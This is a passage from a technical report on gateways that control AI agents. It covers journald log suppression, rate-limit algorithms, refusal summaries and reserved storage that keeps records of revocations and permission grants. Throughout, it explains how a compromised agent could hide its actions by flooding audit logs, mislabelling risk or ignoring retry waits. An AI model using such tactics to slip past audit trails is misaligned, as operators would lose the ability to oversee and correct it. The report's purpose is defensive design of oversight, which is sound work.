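A flood also distorts a simple random sample. If 99 agents each produce 5 events a second and one produces 5,000, about 182 of 200 sampled events will come from the busy agent. Taking two events from each agent instead gives a sample of the same size that represents every agent equally. Where possible, reviewers should sample whole drafts or sessions so that they see related events together.

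#### A separate view for mandatory transitions

Revocations, approvals and policy changes are usually much less common than tool calls, so a separate view can show them all in order, without merging or sampling. If an agent makes 345,600 calls, a reviewer can still see in that view that someone changed its permissions at 14:05.

This works only while the view stays short. Agents can create so many drafts that operators approve hundreds a day, and those approvals may hide a policy change. Routine approvals need to be listed separately or filtered out. The view also omits attacks that use permissions the agent already has. The ten calls that copied customer records would not appear in it because no permission changed.

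## Rate limits on tool calls and on their records

A rate limit can apply to an agent's tool calls or to the records they leave. Suppose an agent tries to read 300 customer files in a minute. If the gateway accepts only 240 calls a minute, it refuses the other 60, and the agent never reads those files. If the gateway accepts every call but writes only 240 log lines a minute, the agent reads all 300 files and 60 of the reads go unrecorded. Both limits protect the system that receives the logs from overload, but the second leaves the audit trail incomplete.

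### How journald suppresses log lines

Many Linux machines use systemd to manage background services, and its component journald collects their log messages. According to systemd's *journald.conf*, journald by default accepts 10,000 messages from each service every 30 seconds. It drops any further messages until the 30 seconds are over and logs how many it dropped. The service keeps running while its messages are being dropped.

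journald raises the limit when more disk space is free, multiplying it by five at 64 GB but leaving it unchanged at 1 MB or less. A gateway that logs 5,000 audit events a second through journald reaches the higher limit in 10 seconds, and journald drops all its events for the next 20. On a nearly full disk, the gateway reaches the limit in two seconds, and journald drops 93 percent of the events. A deletion made while journald is dropping events still takes effect, but the journal has no record of it.

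The journald rate limiter (Poettering, 2011) keeps separate counts for five groups of priorities, so a flood of routine messages cannot use up the allowance for errors. But "notice" and "info" messages share a group, so if a gateway logs revocations as notices and status polling as info, the two compete for the same allowance. Portante (2017) reported that a service at its limit lost all its messages, which doesn't quite match the code but is accurate for a service that logs everything at one priority. Portante asked for a two-tier limit that would drop low-priority messages first, but the maintainers closed the request in 2021 without making the change.

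journald can also lose the count of dropped messages. In Poettering's code, the count stays in memory until the same service logs another message in the same priority group after the interval ends. If the service crashes or goes quiet, the count never appears. When a new service starts logging, journald may clear out its data on inactive services, including any counts it has not yet reported. The result is silent loss.

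All of a gateway's agents count as one service, so one agent can use up the allowance they share. A Red Hat bug report describes the same problem with containers that log through Docker's service. As a workaround, the reporter regularly searched the log for suppression messages to find out which applications were responsible.

Rate limits meant for ordinary messages can also drop audit records. In *nixos/tests/systemd-journal*, Toll repaired an automated test for the Linux distribution NixOS in which rate limits had been dropping audit messages. Operators can turn off journald's rate limit for a gateway, but journald still deletes old files to keep the journal within its default maximum of 4 GB. Sending audit events to a separate sink and limiting the rate of tool calls is safer.

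### Three ways to count calls

Zhu and colleagues' reference gateway for OpenPort accepts up to 240 requests per 60 seconds from each combination of key and client address. The maximum burst size depends on how the gateway counts requests. In the formulas below, *L* is the limit and *W* is the window length in seconds.

A fixed window divides time into blocks of *W* seconds and starts a new count in each. A request at time *t* belongs to block ⌊*t*/*W*⌋, and the gateway accepts it if it has accepted fewer than *L* requests in that block. With a limit of 240 calls per minute, an agent can make 240 calls in the last half-second of one minute and 240 in the first half-second of the next. The gateway accepts all 480 calls within a second, although neither block exceeds the limit.

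With a sliding window, the gateway accepts a request at time *t* if it has accepted fewer than *L* requests between *t* − *W* and *t*, so no 60-second period can contain more than 240 accepted requests. Zhu and colleagues call their rule "fixed-window", but their formula counts accepted requests over the moving interval [*t* − *W*, *t*), which makes it a sliding window. A developer who implemented a fixed window instead would allow bursts up to twice as large.

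An exact sliding window has to store the time of every accepted request. The limiter in pylon_runtime's *rate_limit.rs* keeps such a list for each client address, removes expired entries when a request arrives, and returns the wait time in seconds to refused callers. At eight bytes each, 240 timestamps take up about 2 KB, whereas a fixed window needs only a counter and a start time. An approximation that uses less memory than the exact window keeps one count for the current block and one for the previous block, and estimates the total as if the earlier calls were evenly spread. If all 240 came at the end of the previous minute, the estimate 30 seconds later is 120. The gateway then accepts 120 more, although the past 60 seconds already contain 240.

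A token bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second. Each call uses one token, and the gateway refuses calls when there are none left. If the bucket held *k* tokens at the previous request, then after Δ*t* seconds it holds

min(*b*, *k* + *r*Δ*t*)

An agent that starts with a full bucket can make at most *b* + *rT* calls in *T* seconds. A bucket of 240 tokens that refills at four a second therefore allows 480 calls in a minute, the same as a fixed window, although half of them have to wait for new tokens. To guarantee no more than 240 in any minute, an operator has to accept a smaller burst, a lower average rate, or both:

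| Method | Most calls in one second | Most calls in any 60 seconds | Long-run average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 240 per 60 s | 480 | 480 | 240 |
| Sliding window, 240 per 60 s | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Token bucket, 240 tokens, 4 a second | 244 | 480 | 240 |
| Token bucket, 60 tokens, 3 a second | 63 | 240 | 180 |

The first column matters most for a small queue. A queue with 1,024 places can hold simultaneous bursts from 16 full buckets of 60 tokens, but from only four agents that each use their whole sliding-window allowance at once.

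#### Counting across several servers

OpenPort's reference limiter counts requests within a single process, so an agent that reaches four copies of the gateway can make 960 calls a minute instead of 240. The copies can share a counter, but two of them may read 239 at the same moment and both accept a call, which exceeds the limit. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) lists such race conditions among the main difficulties of distributed limiters, along with the choice between availability and consistency when several machines share state.

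A shared counter also slows every decision. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a gateway that scores each request using the agent's recent history. The gateway handled 920,000 requests a second with the history in local memory, but 470 a second when Fernandez added a 5-millisecond delay to each access.

If the gateway can't reach the shared counter, failing open lets every call through, so an attacker might try to overload the counter first. Failing closed stops every agent. As a compromise, each of four servers could fall back to a local limit of 60 calls a minute.

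### Whose calls to count

OpenPort's limit applies to each pair of key and address, so anyone who uses one stolen key from 100 addresses can make 24,000 calls a minute. A separate limit on the key would prevent this. Zhu and colleagues recommend further quotas by application, tenant (a customer or organization whose data the gateway keeps separate), tool and type of request, but leave them optional. Each way of counting has a different weakness:

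| Limit applies to | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A stolen key | Agents that share a key compete for one allowance |
| Agent | A faulty loop in one agent | Each new agent gets a new allowance |
| Tenant | One customer's agents crowding out another's | One agent can block the same customer's other agents |
| Tool | Overuse of a costly or dangerous function | The flood can move to other tools |
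| Group of agents | Agents that divide up work or start one another | The gateway needs a reliable record of membership |
| Whole gateway | Total load on the sink | One flood can block everyone |

Per-agent limits do not cap the total number of calls. If 250 agents each make 240 calls a minute, the gateway receives 1,000 calls a second. Requests for human approval add up in the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a workflow in which five agents turn one operation into five approval requests. A limit of one request per agent would still allow all five. The paper warns that an attacker could time a dangerous request for a busy period, when reviewers approve without looking closely. It catalogues threats and does not measure how often this one occurs.

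Fernandez calculated how much coordinated agents can do when each has its own limit. By default, his gateway temporarily blocks an agent after three denials, so 1,000 agents can send 3,000 high-risk requests before it blocks them all. He writes that these requests "execute", but the gateway presumably refused them, since denials trigger the block. Either way, an audit trail would contain 3,000 events. In another experiment, each agent got exactly two actions approved on a shared resource before the gateway denied further requests or sent them to a person. Fernandez counts this as a success because the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but that offers little protection if an attacker can create as many agents as they like.

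Broader counters can cause false denials. An earlier version of Fernandez's gateway counted all of an agent's requests together. After 11 harmless reads of public data, it denied a financial transfer that it would otherwise have sent to a person for review. The current version fixed this by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. But an agent can now stay under each limit by spreading its calls over many resources, although a repeated pattern still leads to human review. Fernandez proposes also counting denials for each resource across all agents, but acknowledges that this could block busy, legitimate workloads.

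A gateway can combine several limits and accept a call only if all of them have room. The sink's capacity determines the overall limit. If the sink stores *d* events a second and each call leaves *e* events, the gateway can accept at most *d*/*e* calls a second. For example, an approved OpenPort deletion leaves four events, so a sink that stores 1,000 events a second allows at most 250 deletions a second. The actual limit has to be lower to leave room for records of refusals and mandatory security transitions.

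### When refusals fill the log

A rate limit controls how many calls the gateway accepts, but not how many requests arrive. If an agent sends 5,000 requests a second above its limit, and the gateway writes a 500-byte record of each refusal, those records take up 216 GB a day. With one record of the same size per call, the 240 calls a minute that the gateway accepts add only 173 MB a day.

OpenPort lets a gateway count requests in aggregate if it cannot tie them to an application, expressly to prevent this kind of growth. The gateway must still audit authenticated requests, and the specification lists rate-limit denials among the audit events. Zhu and colleagues don't state whether one summary can cover many denials, but the contrast with unattributed requests suggests that every authenticated denial needs its own event. If so, an agent with a valid key can still flood the audit trail after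 it reaches its limit.

A revoked key may be even worse. The gateway can usually still tell which application the key belonged to, and OpenPort requires it to audit denials caused by revocation. The gateway checks credentials before it applies the rate limit, so it refuses these requests without counting them, and no limit applies to the audit events they produce. The operator needs another limit before the credential check, for example by client address.

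OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, limits failed authentications at the endpoint that receives automated notifications from other services. After 20 failures from one client address in 60 seconds, it refuses further requests from that address for a minute. This caps the number of credentials an attacker can try from one address, but the log still grows if the software records each refused request.

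A gateway can instead write one summary per key per minute. Each key then produces at most 1,440 records a day, whether the gateway refuses ten of its requests or 432 million. Even if 10,000 keys were flooding at once and each summary was 1 KB, the summaries would need only about 14 GB a day.

Requests with invalid credentials need different grouping, because a caller could invent a new key for each request and produce one summary per request. The gateway can group them by network address and, once it reaches a fixed number of groups, put requests from any new address into one final group. It also needs to write a group's count to the log before removing that group from memory, which the old journald code does not do.

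### What a summary has to preserve

RootUsers' *How To Change Log Rate Limiting In Linux* reproduces a journald summary that reads "Suppressed 7124 messages from /system.slice/named.service". The service, a DNS server that translates website names into network addresses, was logging every query. The line gives the number of missing messages and their source, but not what the queries were or when they began and ended.

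Even a summary with a time span can mislead. Tor, a program for anonymous browsing, reports how many similar messages it suppressed "in last" a given number of seconds. Mathewson noted in *Tests for message rate-limiting* that the number of seconds is not exact, because Tor prints its configured interval and the messages may have come from a longer period. A summary therefore needs the actual times of the first and last refusal.

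The following record summarizes one minute of refusals. Some names come from OpenPort, but the summary format and the values are made up for illustration.

```json
{
  "id": "aud_60417",
  "created_at": "2026-10-07T09:15:00Z",
  "action": "agent.refusals.summary",
  "app_id": "app_ledger_bot",
  "key_id": "key_04",
  "code": "agent.rate_limited",
  "endpoint": "POST /api/agent/v1/actions",
  "limit": "240 per 60 s",
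  "count": 300000,
  "count_exact": true,
  "first_at": "2026-10-07T09:14:00.003Z",
  "last_at": "2026-10-07T09:14:59.998Z",
  "peak_per_second": 5210,
  "distinct_ips": 3,
  "task_ids": ["task_118", "task_120"],
  "task_ids_complete": true,
  "sample_event_ids": ["aud_58940", "aud_60416"]
}
```

The samples are the first and last refusals, which the gateway stores in full. It writes the first immediately, so a monitor doesn't have to wait for the end of the minute. A timer closes the summary, so it appears even if the agent sends nothing more. The list of tasks needs a maximum length, and `task_ids_complete` shows whether the gateway left any out.

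Compared with journald's line, this record answers more of an investigator's questions:

| Question | journald's line | Summary above |
|---|---|---|
| How many records are missing? | Yes | Yes |
| Which credential sent the requests? | No | Yes |
| When did the refusals begin and end? | No | Yes |
| Were they steady or in bursts? | No | Partly |
| Which tasks did they belong to? | No | Yes, if the list is complete |
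| What did each request ask for? | No | Only the samples, at most |
| In what order did they arrive? | No | No |

The task identifiers matter when a refusal affects a decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that carried out identity checks for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found tool-call logs that nobody could trace to the corresponding decisions. A summary without task identifiers would create the same problem. If a rate limit stopped an agent from retrieving a document, an investigator would need to know which application the agent then decided without it.

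Merging can lose less information for rate-limit refusals than for policy denials. OpenPort's reference gateway applies its rate limit before it runs any code specific to the request. The tool's name is in the request body, so even an individual record of a rate-limit refusal might not include it. A policy denial comes later, and its record can show exactly what the agent attempted, such as the blocked email in Nian and colleagues' example. A gateway could therefore summarize rate-limit refusals from the second onwards, but store policy denials individually up to a generous limit and merge only those that match in tool, resource and reason.

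### Retries after a refusal

When a web service refuses a request with code 429, it can add a Retry-After header that gives the time to wait. OpenPort recommends both. Without the header, it requires clients to wait conservatively, for example by using exponential backoff with jitter. The maximum wait doubles after each refusal, and the client picks a random time below that maximum. With a starting value *s* and a cap *C*, the wait after refusal number *n* is a random time between 0 and

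min(*C*, *s* × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>)

If *s* is one second and *C* is 60 seconds, the maximum waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 60 seconds.

The randomness matters because agents refused together otherwise tend to return together. Suppose 1,000 agents each need to make one call, and they share a fixed-window limit of 240 calls a minute. If every refused agent retries each second, the gateway issues 96,000 refusals before all the calls succeed. If the refused agents all wait until the start of the next minute, it issues 1,600. If the 760 agents refused at first are spread across later minutes, with no more than 240 in each, every agent needs only one retry and the gateway issues 760 refusals.

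*HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents that run at the same time, coordinates retries centrally for this reason. In one test with 11 agents, 81.8 percent failed when the scheduler limited only the number of simultaneous requests, because it did not handle rate-limit errors or dropped connections. All 11 finished when every mechanism except the rate limiter was on. This small test suggests that a limit without a plan for retries can stop most of the work.

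A gateway can send an agent a recommended wait time but can't make it wait. Developers can build the wait into the harness so that retry timing doesn't depend on the language model. A compromised agent can still ignore the wait, so the gateway needs to summarize refusals as well as enforce a limit.

### Legitimate bursts and incident response

Rate limits can delay urgent work that looks like a flood. If responders use an agent to fetch 17,000 records, about the number of attacker events in the Hugging Face log, and each needs a separate call, a limit of 240 calls a minute stretches the work to about 70 minutes. A limit that counts all of an agent's requests together can also block the most important one, as it did in Fernandez's test. An agent that has read many records may be denied when it then tries to freeze an account.

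Batch requests solve part of this, since a call that returns 100 records counts as only one call against the limit. The gateway's audit event then has to list the records returned, or the limit will make the audit trail less detailed. Emergency controls can also cover many agents at once. OpenPort recommends a switch that disables an entire application, so an operator does not have to revoke its keys one by one.

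Responders also need an allowance that agents cannot use up. If both share one gateway-wide limit, an attacker's requests can keep responders out. An operator can reserve part of the total for responders and raise their limit during an incident, as long as the sink can handle the extra events. Anyone who steals a responder's credential also gets the higher limit, so the increase needs an expiry time and an audit event naming the person who made it.

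## How to guarantee the record of mandatory security transitions

A mandatory security transition is a change of security state whose record must never disappear silently, such as giving an agent permission to delete transactions. During a flood, a gateway can summarize 300,000 rate-limit refusals in one record and lose little information, but it must preserve the record of who gave that permission. To do this, the gateway has to recognize the change, reserve space for the record and, in most cases, save the record before the change takes effect.

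### Which changes belong in the class

A change belongs in the class if an investigator who lacked its record could be wrong about what an agent had the power to do, or about which events the trail covers. Five kinds of change meet this test:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | An operator issues or revokes an agent's key |
| Policy | An operator lets an agent delete transactions without approval for an hour |
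| High-risk action | An operator approves a deletion, and the gateway carries it out |
| Logging | Someone shortens the retention period or disconnects a sink |
| Limit | The gateway suspends an agent, or someone lifts the suspension |

Published specifications already list many of these changes. In OpenPort, Zhu and colleagues require an admin interface where people issue and revoke keys, edit policies and decide on drafts. Sharif adds pauses, key rotations and changes in an agent's trust level. ACGP's *Audit & Privacy Controls* (2026), part of a protocol for governing agents, requires a record of every operation on encryption and signing keys. An agent's move to a profile with different retention periods is also a security event, and implementations must keep its record for the longest period that applies.

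Microsoft's audit specification defines twelve standard types of governance event, including blocked tool calls and suspected prompt injection, but none for a revoked key or a changed policy. Implementers may add other types, and another component of the toolkit records changes in an agent's privilege level.

The class of mandatory security transitions has to stay small. Ordinary reads and denials do not belong in it, because they do not change the agent's powers and an agent can produce them at will.

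The gateway must assign the class, since a compromised agent could label a payment as routine to keep it out of the protected log, or label every status check as a policy change to fill that log. Sharif's format has an optional field for the agent's estimate of an action's risk, which the gateway should ignore when assigning the class. OpenPort stores each tool's risk level on the server, where the gateway can look it up. The gateway's inputs also need protection. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) warns that a compromised agent could alter the information used to judge it if the software supplying that information runs in the same process. It suggests running that software in a separate process or signing the fields.

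### Recording a change step by step

Suppose an operator gives the bookkeeping agent permission to delete transactions. The following procedure combines standard database techniques with elements of the specifications:

1. The gateway gives the change a unique identifier and looks up its class.
2. It reserves enough space for two records, one of the intention and one of the outcome.
3. It writes the intention to a write-ahead log, a durable local file, and waits for the disk to confirm the write.
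4. It changes the permission and stores the identifier alongside the new setting.
5. It writes the outcome to the same log.
6. It sends both records to the sink, and frees their space only when the sink confirms that it has stored them.

The gateway should reserve space for both the intention and outcome records at the start. If it reserves space only for the intention, it could change the permission and then have no room to record the outcome.

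If the gateway crashes, it has to finish or abandon interrupted changes before it accepts new calls. Otherwise, the agent could use a permission whose status nobody has established. What the gateway finds depends on when it crashed:

| Time of crash | What is on disk | What the gateway does on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 3 finishes | Old permission, no complete record | Releases the space |
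| Between steps 3 and 4 | Intention, old permission | Records "not applied" |
| Between steps 4 and 5 | Intention, new permission | Finds the identifier and records "applied" |
| Between steps 5 and 6 | Both records, new permission | Sends the records again |

If a revocation is interrupted, the gateway should instead complete it, because a revocation that fails unnoticed leaves a dangerous key in use. An interrupted grant takes the operator only a minute to repeat.

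If permissions and audit records are in the same database, one transaction can save both, so a crash leaves either both or neither. The records still need a copy elsewhere, because an intruder who controls that database could alter the permission and its history together.

#### Replaying records without repeating actions

After a crash, it may be unclear whether the sink received a record, so the gateway sends it again. The sink compares identifiers and ignores duplicates, so sending a record twice has the same effect as sending it once. This is called idempotent replay. ACGP's recovery procedure follows this pattern. It scans the write-ahead log for records that never reached the main store, replays them in their original order, skips any the store already has, and reports how many it replayed and how long that took.

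Replaying a record must never repeat the action it describes. Suppose the gateway sends a payment and crashes before recording the result. Zhu and colleagues require each combination of application and idempotency key to lead to only one execution, so a repeated request returns the stored result. After this crash, however, there is no stored result, and a gateway that checked only for a stored result might pay again. The intention record prevents this if it contains the key. On restart, the gateway finds an intention without an outcome and queries the payment service to find out whether it has already processed that key. If the service can't confirm either way, the gateway should record the outcome as "unknown", and a person has to investigate.

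#### What counts as written

Operating systems usually hold new data in memory before moving it to disk, so a power cut can destroy a record that a program has already written. ACGP's sample configuration moves its write-ahead log to disk every 100 milliseconds. At 5,000 events a second, a crash could destroy about 500 events. That loss may be acceptable for status checks, but a gateway has to wait until the record is on disk before it grants a permission.

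Waiting for each write to be confirmed limits how many changes the gateway can handle. If a confirmed write takes 5 milliseconds and the gateway makes one at a time, it can make 200 writes a second. Each change needs two writes, so the gateway can handle 100 changes a second. It can raise this limit by saving several waiting records in one write.

### Separate queues and reserved storage

In a shared queue, the record of a revocation waits behind thousands of status checks and may be lost with them. Giving mandatory transitions their own queue solves this only if that queue also has its own worker. If both queues share a worker, a failed export can delay both for ten seconds, the default timeout in Microsoft's toolkit.

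The queues can share a sink if the worker for mandatory transitions has priority. Priority could otherwise shut out ordinary events, but a limit on the rate of transitions prevents that. If the sink accepts 1,000 records a second and transitions never exceed 100 a second, ordinary events still have capacity for at least 900.

Two queues on one disk can still fail together when the disk fills. The gateway therefore needs a separate partition, or a file whose disk space it has already allocated. Setting the file's length is not enough, because many file systems don't assign space until a program writes data.

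ACGP's sample write-ahead log is 512 MB, with an alert at 80 percent of capacity. At 440 bytes an event, a flood of 5,000 events a second would fill it in just under four minutes, about 47 seconds after the alert. The sample reserves no space for important records, so there might be no room to record a revocation in the fifth minute.

Records also need a fixed maximum size, so that the number that will fit in the reserve is known. OpenPort requires a written justification before it executes a high-risk action without approval, and the agent's request contains that text, so a long justification could use up the reserve. The gateway can put a short version and a hash in the protected log and keep the full text in ordinary storage.

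Tamper protection complicates the separation. In Sharif's format, every record contains a hash of the previous record in the session, so a gateway that drops a status check breaks the link to the revocation after it. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping revocations, suspensions and restorations in their own append-only store, where each entry refers to an earlier one. An investigator must be able to reconstruct the chain from that store alone, so losses in the main log don't break it.

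### What the specifications require

These documents use "MUST" for a requirement and "SHOULD" for a recommendation. They differ on whether the record has to come before the action and on what happens when the record can't be saved.

Sharif's draft requires each record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. In most systems, only denials and escalations to a person must be recorded beforehand. Payments, delegations to other agents and changes to outside data must also be recorded beforehand only in systems that EU law classes as high-risk. The draft therefore gives the strictest protection to events that an attacker can easily generate. A gateway can safely refuse a call and record the refusal a second later, but an unrecorded approval can do lasting harm.

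The draft also makes it hard to prove that a record was written before the action it describes. The timestamp gives the time of the event, not of the write, so an investigator has to trust the recorder's label. Sharif recommends outside timestamps for more trusted deployments, which add 50 to 200 milliseconds per record. The result field can also mislead, because a record written before a payment is marked "success" if the gateway authorized it, even if the gateway crashed before paying. Marking the record "authorized" would be safer.

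ACGP deals mainly with storage failures. If the main store fails, the system must save records in a write-ahead log, keep retrying, preserve their order, and "expose bounded backpressure behavior when buffers near capacity". ACGP doesn't specify whether the system should do this by slowing agents down, refusing their calls or some other means. It also doesn't require the record to precede the action, but the system must save a record before redacting or reducing it, which may rule out merging repeated events before storage to save space.

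Under Sato's draft, the component that enforces policy "MUST NOT allow any agent, application, or principal to suppress, modify, or delete" audit records. This prevents someone from switching off the record of a revocation, but a full disk can still prevent that record from being written. The draft does cover a related failure, in which the system cannot sign a session's final record. The system must then keep the session open, raise a critical alert and retry. The deployment determines what the agent may do in the meantime.

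Microsoft's audit specification takes the opposite approach: "Audit capture MUST NOT block the critical path of governance decisions." Write-ahead logging is only a recommendation. The policy engine in the same toolkit must deny an action if evaluation fails unexpectedly, and must produce an audit entry for every decision. Because the function that writes audit entries must not raise an error, a failed write never triggers that denial. The engine's rules for outside policy services also conflict. Under one rule, errors in these services lead to a denial, but under another, if all of them fail, the default action applies, and the standard default is to allow.

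| Specification | Must the record come first? | If the record cannot be saved | Separate space for important records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | For denials and escalations, and for more actions in high-risk systems | An error record after recovery | No |
| ACGP | No rule | Write-ahead log, retries and backpressure | No |
| Sato | For some changes | Session close waits if signing fails | Yes |
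| Microsoft | Claimed, but callers cannot confirm it | Decisions continue | No |

None of these documents is an established standard. Sharif's and Sato's are Internet-Drafts that expire in February 2027, ACGP is an alpha version, and both Microsoft specifications are marked as drafts. There is little evidence of adoption. Sharif thanks unnamed implementers who built production code from the previous version and whose comments led to the rules on writing records first. Sato reports that independent testing at an IETF hackathon found three ambiguities in how to build the hashes that protect a session's records. Microsoft has released its toolkit as working software. None of this evidence shows how a deployed system behaves when its log fills up.

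### Fail closed or fail open

A gateway that fails closed refuses an action if it cannot save the record. Like halting a machine when its disk is full, this prevents attackers from acting unrecorded but lets anyone who can fill the log shut down the service. Failing closed also gives operators a reason to repair logging quickly, since broken logging may go unrepaired for weeks if the gateway keeps working without it.

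Refusing an action can itself cause harm. A delayed invoice payment usually does little damage, but an agent that blocks stolen bank cards needs to keep working during an attack. Each extra step that must succeed before the agent can act adds another way to stop the service. At Sato's highest conformance level, the system cannot confirm that a session has closed until it has submitted the session's record to an outside transparency log.

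With reserved storage for approvals, revocations and suspensions, the gateway can still carry out and record these actions when a flood fills the ordinary log. It can refuse ordinary writes and perhaps continue low-risk reads, provided that it counts the reads it could not record. Microsoft's policy engine already protects itself by rejecting new requests when ten are active, its default limit. Refusing a few dangerous actions to protect the audit trail would not be very different.

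### A split rule for grants and revocations

The gateway should refuse a change that adds privileges if it cannot record the change, because an unrecorded grant can hide an attack. It should never delay a revocation because the log has no space, since the delay lets an attack continue. This rule is this report's own analysis, and none of the specifications states it in full.

Parts of the specifications agree with this rule. Zhu and colleagues require revocation to take effect immediately at every endpoint. In Sato's draft, an agent in recovery cannot receive new authority until the system has saved a record restoring the agent. But Sato also requires the system to save a record before it suspends an authorization policy that a change in the law has made outdated. Saving the record first is right if the policy forbids something, because suspending it gives agents more power. If the policy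 permits something, a full log would block the suspension and keep the outdated permission in force. A signing failure could similarly leave open the session of an agent that has lost its authority, so the gateway would have to refuse that agent's calls in the meantime.

#### Where the rule is hard to apply

Many changes are easy to classify. Approving a draft, raising a limit and reducing logging all add power, while rejecting a draft and lowering a limit remove it. Other changes are less obvious:

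- **Removing an entry from a list.** In Microsoft's policy engine, an empty list of permitted tools means that the agent may use every tool. Deleting the last entry therefore grants far more than it removes.
- **Replacing a policy.** A new policy may forbid payments but permit deletions. The gateway should treat it as adding power unless it can show that every change is a restriction.
- **Rotating a key.** The operator issues a new key and revokes the old one. If the gateway refuses the new key because the log is full, a routine rotation should stop there, or the agent will have no key at all. An emergency revocation should go ahead.
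- **Revoking a defender's access.** An intruder with an operator's account could fill the log and then lock out the people responding to the attack. Removing a responder's access restricts that person but gives the intruder more freedom.

Automatic comparisons can misjudge whether a policy change tightens security. Microsoft's policy engine defines when one policy is "stricter than" another, but the definition leaves out the list of permitted tools and the setting that logs every call. Someone could add a payment tool, turn off that logging and lower the token limit from 4,096 to 4,095, and the new policy would count as stricter. The definition also compares only the number of text patterns each policy blocks, so it would miss a change that replaced a pattern blocking passwords with two harmless ones. If a gateway used this comparison to decide which changes may go unrecorded, it could fail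 to record changes that seriously weaken security.

#### Paying for a revocation in advance

The gateway can avoid most of these conflicts by reserving space for a revocation record when it issues a credential. If it cannot reserve the space, it does not issue the credential. An operator can then revoke any issued credential even if the rest of the log is full. At 1 KB per record, the reservations for 1,000 credentials need only 1 MB. The gateway must reserve space again before it restores a revoked credential.

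Some revocation records need more than 1 KB. If Sato's system stops an agent partway through its work, it must also record the last completed action, any irreversible actions and a possible way to undo the rest. A person then decides whether to reverse, complete or abandon the work, or to postpone the decision. The gateway can reserve space for a short record of the most important facts and store the details elsewhere.

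Reserved space doesn't help if the disk fails. The gateway can spend, say, 50 milliseconds trying to save the record. If that fails, it can revoke the key anyway and send the record to another machine. The revocation has to survive a restart, because a crash could make the key valid again if the gateway keeps the revocation only in memory. A gateway that cannot save the revocation anywhere should refuse all calls after a restart until an operator has confirmed which keys are valid. For responders' accounts, the gateway can require a second person's approval before making an unrecorded revocation.

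### When state changes are the flood

Reserved storage keeps ordinary events from crowding out transition records, but a flood of transitions can still fill it. An agent can cause many transitions without admin rights. Suppose the gateway suspends an agent after repeated denials and automatically lifts the suspension a few seconds later. An agent that triggers this every 20 seconds causes three suspensions and three restorations a minute. Agents can also cause transitions by starting other agents or by creating many drafts that a hurried operator approves.

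Merging these records would defeat their purpose. If an operator grants a permission at 14:05 and revokes it at 14:06, the net change is zero, but the agent could have deleted every transaction during that minute. The gateway therefore has to limit the changes instead of merging their records.

Making automatic changes last longer reduces how many must be recorded. If a suspension lasts at least ten minutes, an agent can cause a total of no more than about 12 suspensions and restorations an hour, instead of 360. For 1,000 agents, that reduces the maximum daily volume from 8.64 GB to 288 MB at 1 KB per change. A mistaken suspension also does more harm if it lasts longer, so operators need a way to lift it early.

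A bulk change, such as disabling a whole application, can use one record, but a batch approval has to list every draft so that investigators know what the operator approved. At 11 bytes each, 200 draft identifiers take up 2.2 KB, so the gateway should count that approval as three changes of 1 KB. Counting it as one would let large batches exceed the reserve.

### How large the reserve should be

If *A* agents can each cause *c* changes a minute, each change takes up *s* bytes, and the sink may be unavailable for *T* minutes, the reserve has to hold

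*R* = *A* × *c* × *s* × *T*

For 1,000 agents, six changes a minute, 1 KB per change and a 24-hour outage, this is

1,000 × 6 × 1,000 × 1,440 = 8.64 billion bytes, or about 8.6 GB

The 1 KB for each change has to hold two records, one of the intention and one of the outcome. Two records the size of OpenPort's 440-byte example would fit, but two of Sharif's minimal records could need 1.6 KB, which would raise the reserve to 13.8 GB. ACGP's sample 512 MB write-ahead log would last about 85 minutes at 100 changes a second and 1 KB per change, even if it held nothing else.

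Protecting every tool call in the same way would take much more space. If each of the 1,000 agents made 240 calls a minute and each call produced one 440-byte event, storing the events from a 24-hour outage would take 152 GB. The reserve for mandatory transitions is about 6 percent of that.

#### Keeping the total within the reserve

The calculation holds only if the gateway enforces each number in it. If an agent has already caused six changes in a minute, the gateway refuses the seventh and suspends the agent. The suspension also needs a record, so the gateway reserves space for that record when it registers the agent, as it does for a revocation. Only a person should be able to lift this kind of suspension, because restoring the agent automatically would let it start again.

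The limit has to apply over a sliding one-minute window, because fixed minutes would allow a double burst where two of them meet. Revocations never count towards the limit, since an agent could otherwise use up its allowance to stop its own key from being revoked. Changes by operators need a limit as well, in case someone steals an operator's account or runs a faulty script.

The number of agents also needs a limit. Each agent's share of the reserve is 8.64 MB, so a gateway with an 8.64 GB reserve has to refuse the 1,001st agent or make it share another agent's allowance. Sharing is better for agents that other agents start, as it is with rate limits on tool calls.

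When the outage ends, the reserve stays partly full until the sink clears the backlog. If the sink accepts 1,000 changes per second while 100 new ones arrive per second, it clears a backlog of 8.64 million in 2 hours and 40 minutes. The reserve would have less room for another outage during that period. An operator who expects repeated outages needs a larger reserve or a faster sink.

If the sink is still unavailable when the reserve is nearly full, the gateway stops accepting changes that add power. It can still revoke and suspend, because the records of those actions have their own space. Most fleets would take far longer than a day to reach this point. At a tenth of the maximum rate, the reserve would last ten days.

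### What the guarantee depends on

No finite system can record an unlimited number of changes during an outage of unlimited length. It can guarantee records up to a stated limit and refuse further changes that add power. That guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every change of security state passes through the gateway, including changes that administrators make directly in the database.
- The gateway correctly identifies mandatory transitions and enforces the limits on agents, changes and record size.
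- The reserved space is available only to these records.
- When the disk confirms a write, the data will survive a power cut.
- At least one copy of the log survives until the sink has stored its records.
- Someone restores the sink before the reserve runs out, or accepts that the gateway will refuse new grants and approvals.

The gateway is less likely to lose every copy of a record if it copies the record to a second machine before applying the change. This adds a network delay, and the gateway needs a rule for when the second machine is unavailable. The split rule can apply here too, so that grants wait for both copies and revocations do not.

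The guarantee does not cover a compromised gateway. Sato acknowledges that an attacker who controls the enforcement component could sign false records that pass every check, including a record that restores an agent's authority. According to the draft, implementers must not claim protection against this if the component is a library inside the application or an isolated process. Such a claim requires hardware that can prove which software is running.

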